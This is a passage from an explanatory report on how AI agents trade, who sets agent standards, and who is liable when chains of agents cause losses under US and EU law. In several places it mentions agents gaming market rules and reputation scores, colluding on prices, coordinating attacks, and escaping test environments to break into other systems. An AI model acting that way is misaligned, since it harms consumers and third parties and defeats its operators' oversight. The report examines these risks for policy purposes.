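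Their *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses how closely such a market should connect to the human economy. In a fully separate market, agents trade in a currency that nobody can exchange for money, so a crash stays within that market. But an agent there can't book a real hotel room. Most useful markets will need some connection, and people will have to decide how much money can move between the two economies and how fast.

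This approach doesn't depend on every agent behaving well. In the shared lake example described earlier, if one fleet's agent shows restraint, the others can catch the fish it leaves. But if the market sells a fixed number of fishing permits, the fish stock survives even when every agent is greedy, as long as nobody can fish without a permit.

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that slows or pauses a market when it moves too fast. In the insurance example, suppose 10,000 agents want to switch to the same insurer on the same day. If the market lets only 1,000 switch each day, the insurer can see the demand coming and adjust its price before the rest arrive. Stock exchanges adopted stronger circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to temporarily wipe about $1 trillion off the value of American shares. The evidence that circuit breakers would work in markets of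 language-model agents is still mostly by analogy.

### Can agents game the rules?

An agent that knows a market will pause once prices fall 5% has a reason to sell when they have fallen 4%, which makes the pause more likely. Reid and colleagues would keep the trigger secret. But then traders can't tell whether the operator applied the rule fairly or paused the market to help a friend. An independent auditor who knows the trigger could solve part of this problem.

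Reputation is even easier to game. If a market rates agents by the share of their deals that went well, an agent can complete 99 honest deals worth $10 each, cheat on one worth $5,000, and still have a 99% rating. Weighting deals by value would help, but the market would learn about the fraud only after it happened.

One party can also inflate its agents' reputations through a *Sybil attack*, in which it registers many identities and has them praise each other. The obvious defence is to link identities to principals, so that a hundred reviews from one principal count as one. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when summarising other agents' reports. They know of no working reputation system that solves both problems. Even without false reviews, reputation was less effective at promoting cooperation than contracts or mediation in the social dilemmas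 described earlier.

### Who would run it?

The operator of a market for agents can see its trades, set its fees and decide who may join. If the operator also sells its own agents, it has a reason to favour them. Competition between several markets would reduce this power, but each operator would see only part of what agents do, and an agent banned from one market could move to another. Common identifiers would let operators share bans, but a wrongly banned agent could then be shut out of every market.

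Power can also build up among the traders. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers giving every user's agent an equal starting budget for auctions of scarce resources, so that rich users couldn't outbid everyone else. But stronger models got better prices in the bargaining experiments, so equal budgets wouldn't produce equal results. Reid and colleagues describe a possible loop in which a capable agent earns more, buys more computing power and becomes more capable still. They suggest taxes or ceilings, which would again need somebody with the power to impose them.

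Surveillance is perhaps the most serious objection for ordinary users. If every agent is linked to a verified person and every deal is recorded, the records could show what people buy, which illnesses they ask about and how much they can afford to pay. Cryptography can limit this, for example by letting an agent prove that its user has enough money without revealing the balance. But investigators want to be able to trace an agent to a person, and any system that allows this can also be misused. Requiring a court order to look up a name would be a reasonable compromise, at least in countries with independent courts.

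### What about agents that stay outside?

On the open internet, joining an oversight scheme is voluntary. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are malicious. If 95% of the honest agents join and the malicious ones don't, about 510 agents remain outside, and about 2% of them are malicious, compared with 0.1% of all agents. Staying outside is therefore a useful warning sign, but a shop that refuses every outsider turns away about 50 honest agents for each malicious one.

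A shop could instead let outsiders browse but require an identifier before they pay or see personal data. This would give honest agents a reason to join the scheme without shutting the others out completely. It works best where agents need something from the scheme's members, such as goods or a payment service.

The system does little about agents that need nothing from the members. A group of agents that communicates through a public wiki and runs on stolen or private computers can ignore it. For those agents, defenders still have to rely on ordinary security and on the computers' owners noticing that something is wrong.

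## Who sets the rules, and who is liable for harm?

Companies that sell agents and cloud services write most of the rules for how agents interact, and these rules are voluntary. When agents cause a loss, courts mostly apply general contract, negligence and product liability law, much of which predates AI agents.

### Who writes the standards?

According to Techzine, the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A and MCP, has a Technical Committee and a Governing Board that handles strategy, budget and membership policy. In February the foundation appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services to chair the board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). By October the foundation had 305 members, including the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation.

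Membership doesn't give an organisation control over A2A's text. Forkast reports that A2A and MCP each have their own technical steering committee. In August 2025, A2A's committee members came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. These companies have the expertise, and they want a protocol that customers trust. But they would also have to pay to meet any new requirement, and no seat was reserved for consumers or small businesses. Outsiders do have some access to the foundation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, says in its *NIST RFI Response* that it belongs to a foundation working group on agent governance.

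The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised OAuth, is more open. Anyone can join its mailing lists and submit a draft, so a draft about agents means little until a working group adopts it. NIST's *Back to the Future* points to some work that is further along, including Transaction Tokens, which would carry a user's permission along a chain of calls and help narrow it at each step. These tokens are close to the signed delegation that A2A lacks.

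The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a community group on agent protocols, but such groups can publish only reports, not official W3C standards. W3C's existing standard for decentralised identifiers probably matters more for now, because the Agent Network Protocol builds on it.

### What has the US government published?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, with American leadership in international bodies; community-led open-source protocols; and research on agent security and identity. The initiative's guidelines are voluntary.

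NIST first asked for comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worries about these threats hold back adoption. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position in the filings, including those from Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one.

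NIST has also published a concept paper and two blog posts on agent identity. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the identity project isn't aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may be. The work's main limitation for A2A is that, for now, it addresses the easier case, in which a company manages agents it already knows.

After the summer's incidents, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents. The measures include limiting communication between agents to intended channels, telling affected outsiders and notifying the government.

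The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that get around their operator's limits. An action counts as instructed if the operator or an adversary directed it, for example through prompt injection. It is less clear how the definition applies when one agent instructs another. The agent that resumed its attack in July after another posted "GO" was following an instruction, but not one from the operator or an obvious adversary. This would probably still count as a control incident, since nobody had instructed the group as a whole.

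### What can a voluntary standard compel?

None of these bodies can fine a company for ignoring a rule marked MUST. A voluntary standard gets its force from elsewhere.

Large customers, including governments, can write a standard into their contracts. NIST already has an agreement with the agency that runs much of federal purchasing to help evaluate AI before the government buys it. In Europe, a company that follows an officially recognised standard under the AI Act is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the committee drafting those standards draws its members largely from industry. The same kinds of companies therefore influence the binding rules too.

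Courts can also use a standard as evidence of what a careful company does, but following it isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned the crews about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the American court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to take an obvious precaution. A company whose agent caused harm through a known gap in A2A could face the same argument.

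### A thousand chairs

Suppose a hotel needs 100 chairs at $60 each. Its purchasing agent, A, gives the job to a sourcing company's agent, B, which asks a third company's agent, C, to place the order. B's message to C reads "chairs, boxes of ten, quantity 100". C orders 100 boxes. The supplier makes 1,000 chairs to order, and the hotel gets a bill for $60,000 instead of $6,000.

Reed and colleagues note that a United Nations model law on automated contracts makes the user of a system responsible for what the system agrees to, unless the other party knew or should have realised that it was acting in an unintended way. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it, but its rule is a sensible guide. Under that rule, the hotel might not have to pay for the thousand chairs if the supplier knew it had 40 rooms, because the supplier should probably have questioned the order.

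This supplier may not have known that a hotel was involved, because A2A doesn't carry the identity of the original principal. The order may have seemed to come from C's company. A court would then have to decide who the buyer was, based on whose name C used and what authority the hotel had given. A signed spending limit of $10,000, visible to the supplier, would have settled most of these questions, but AP2 doesn't yet let one shopping agent pass its mandate to another.

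If the hotel has to pay, it can claim against B's company, which agreed to buy 100 chairs and usually can't escape that promise by using a subcontractor. But business software terms often cap the seller's liability. If the cap is a year's fees of $600, the hotel recovers $600 of its extra $54,000. B's company can then claim from C's company, but usually only for its own loss, which is also $600. The hotel has no contract with C's company. So the hotel loses $53,400, and the company whose agent misread the message loses at most $600.

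### Negligence and product liability

The hotel could instead sue C's company for *negligence*, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. English and American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, unless the two sides had a special relationship, such as that between a client and an adviser. The hotel would probably struggle to show such a relationship, because it had never heard of C's company.

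It would also have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the AI works. That argument seems to excuse C's company too easily. Nobody could have predicted this exact misreading, but ordering systems have always made mistakes with quantities, and a limit on order size would have caught this one. The argument is stronger for behaviour that nobody has seen before, though such behaviour becomes harder to call unforeseeable as more incidents are published.

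In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that passenger dealt directly with the airline, while the hotel is two contracts away from C's company.

*Product liability* requires a defect, but not carelessness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply to agents. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would help a family whose heating agent let the pipes freeze and burst. It doesn't help the hotel, because it compensates individuals for injury and for damage to property or data, not businesses for lost money. American states' rules on defective products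 also tend to exclude purely financial losses.

### Where proof fails

Even under more generous law, the hotel would have to show what went wrong, and B's and C's companies will disagree about whether B's message was clear. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know about a risk: a supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier hasn't noticed it, or it arises only when different companies' technologies interact. The problem with the chairs is an example of the third. B's wording would have been harmless with an agent that counted chairs, and C might have passed every test if its partner in those tests counted boxes.

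A court can order the companies to hand over their records, if they kept any. Signed messages would prove what each agent sent, but not why C read the quantity as it did. C's own explanation may be plausible but false. Running C again may give a different answer, and C's owner may have replaced its model by then.

The hotel may have made things worse by giving agent A a manager's password. NIST warns that people often do this and that it leaves gaps in accountability. If the hotel did, the log would show that the manager placed the order, and the hotel would first have to prove that an agent was involved.

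The revised directive eases some of these problems by allowing a court to presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission had proposed similar help for negligence claims in an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. So the burden of proof is much the same as before for someone who has only lost money, and a dispute among several companies could easily cost more than $54,000.

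### Can sellers break the law without agreeing?

Tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without agreeing to do so, is usually legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits agreements, and the Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". European law also covers "concerted practices", which can be much looser than an agreement but still involve some contact between the companies. Two petrol stations whose programs separately learned not to undercut each other would probably break neither law, even if drivers paid as much as they would under a cartel.

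If real companies had run the vending-machine agents that agreed by email on a minimum price of $2.15, the emails would be strong evidence of an agreement. A court would still have to decide whether the companies had made it or only their agents had. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question about an outside contractor in *VM Remonts* (2016). It held that a company is liable if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. A court could apply the same test to an agent bought from a vendor, and published experiments in which agents form cartels make the risk easier to foresee.

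The law has good reason to tolerate tacit collusion. A seller that sees a rival's price and declines to undercut it is doing something ordinary, and a court can't sensibly order it to ignore what it saw. Some legislators have targeted the software instead. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts pricing software that competitors share. Its definition may cover two sellers that use the same language model, but a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Separate agents that drift towards high prices are still largely not covered by the law.

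### The EU AI Act and a chain of agents

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as AI in regulated products or in listed areas like hiring and education. Ordering chairs isn't on the list. Suppose instead that an employer's recruiting agent asks a second company's agent to check applicants' qualifications, and that agent asks a third agent to score them.

Article 14 requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, broadly the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. In the example, a recruiter can stop the first agent but not the third, and can't interpret a score from an agent whose workings are hidden.

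It is unclear whether the chain is one system or three. If it is three, people might oversee each one properly while nobody oversees the final ranking. If it is one, some company must be responsible for a system whose parts it didn't choose. Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. That works for suppliers chosen in advance, but there is no such agreement when an agent finds a partner through an Agent Card while it is working.

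Gardhouse and colleagues find another weakness in the Act. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer's own duties are limited. It must assign competent people, monitor the system according to the instructions, and suspend it if serious risks appear. The Act doesn't clearly require it to carry out the provider's more complex measures, although it is closest to what the system does.

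In June 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Duties on the developers of general-purpose models already apply, and a voluntary code helps developers meet them. The code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk to consider, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about how to control agents.

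Legal scholars disagree about how serious the mismatch is. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is based on the idea of a bounded product with a stable level of risk and clearly divided responsibilities, and that agents don't fit it. They call its assumptions about stopping and reversing an agent's actions naive. Nannini and colleagues argue, in effect, that the Act applies to AI systems regardless of their design. They say its definition of an AI system fully covers agents, so the existing duties apply in principle, and the problem is that companies lack guidance.

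Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They treat this as a reason to keep such an agent off the market, while Gardhouse and colleagues treat it as a reason to change how regulation works. For chains of agents, Gardhouse and colleagues' view seems more convincing. Nannini and colleagues tell providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, but nobody can complete that inventory for an agent that chooses its partners as it goes.

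Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, propose spreading responsibility along the supply chain. The regulated user would remain primarily responsible, and others would be responsible according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. This is fairer than blaming one company for everything, but it requires the evidence the hotel couldn't get.

### Investigations, bills and reporting duties

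The incidents of 2026 have put pressure on regulators. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, does not cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the attack on Hugging Face may fall outside the Act.

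In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would matter most to a victim like Hugging Face, which had no contract covering what OpenAI's agents did. How much it would help the hotel is less clear, because C's company may have built its agent on someone else's model.

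Some states already require incident reports. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These laws cover severe harm and apply to model developers, so they don't require a report when two ordinary businesses' agents misunderstand each other. Regulators will therefore learn little from them about the most common failures.

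### Binding rules now, or later?

The best argument for binding rules is that some protections work only if everyone adopts them. A signed record of who requested a job is of little use if the second agent in the chain doesn't pass the record on. A company that adds such records alone pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Voluntary standards also don't protect people who never chose to deal with agents.

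The argument for waiting is that nobody knows yet which rules to write. A law passed in 2025 might have required version 0.3 of A2A, which the project replaced within a year. Detailed rules would also cost small companies proportionally more than the large ones that sit on the committees. The EU's experience somewhat supports waiting, since it wrote the AI Act before agents were common and then had to postpone much of it.

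But legislators could decide who pays without choosing a message format. EU law already has such a rule for package holidays. The company that sells the package is responsible to the traveller even if the hotel is at fault, and it can then recover the money from the hotel. Under a similar rule, B's company would owe the buyer of the chairs the extra $54,000, regardless of its terms, and would then have to pursue C's company for the money. That seems fair, because B's company chose C and could have insisted on a size limit, a clear record or insurance.

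B's company would probably raise its prices or stop hiring agents it didn't know, which would slow the growth of an open market. The rule also works only when there is a seller at the front of the chain, so it wouldn't help a shop whose website goes down under the combined traffic of many unconnected agents.
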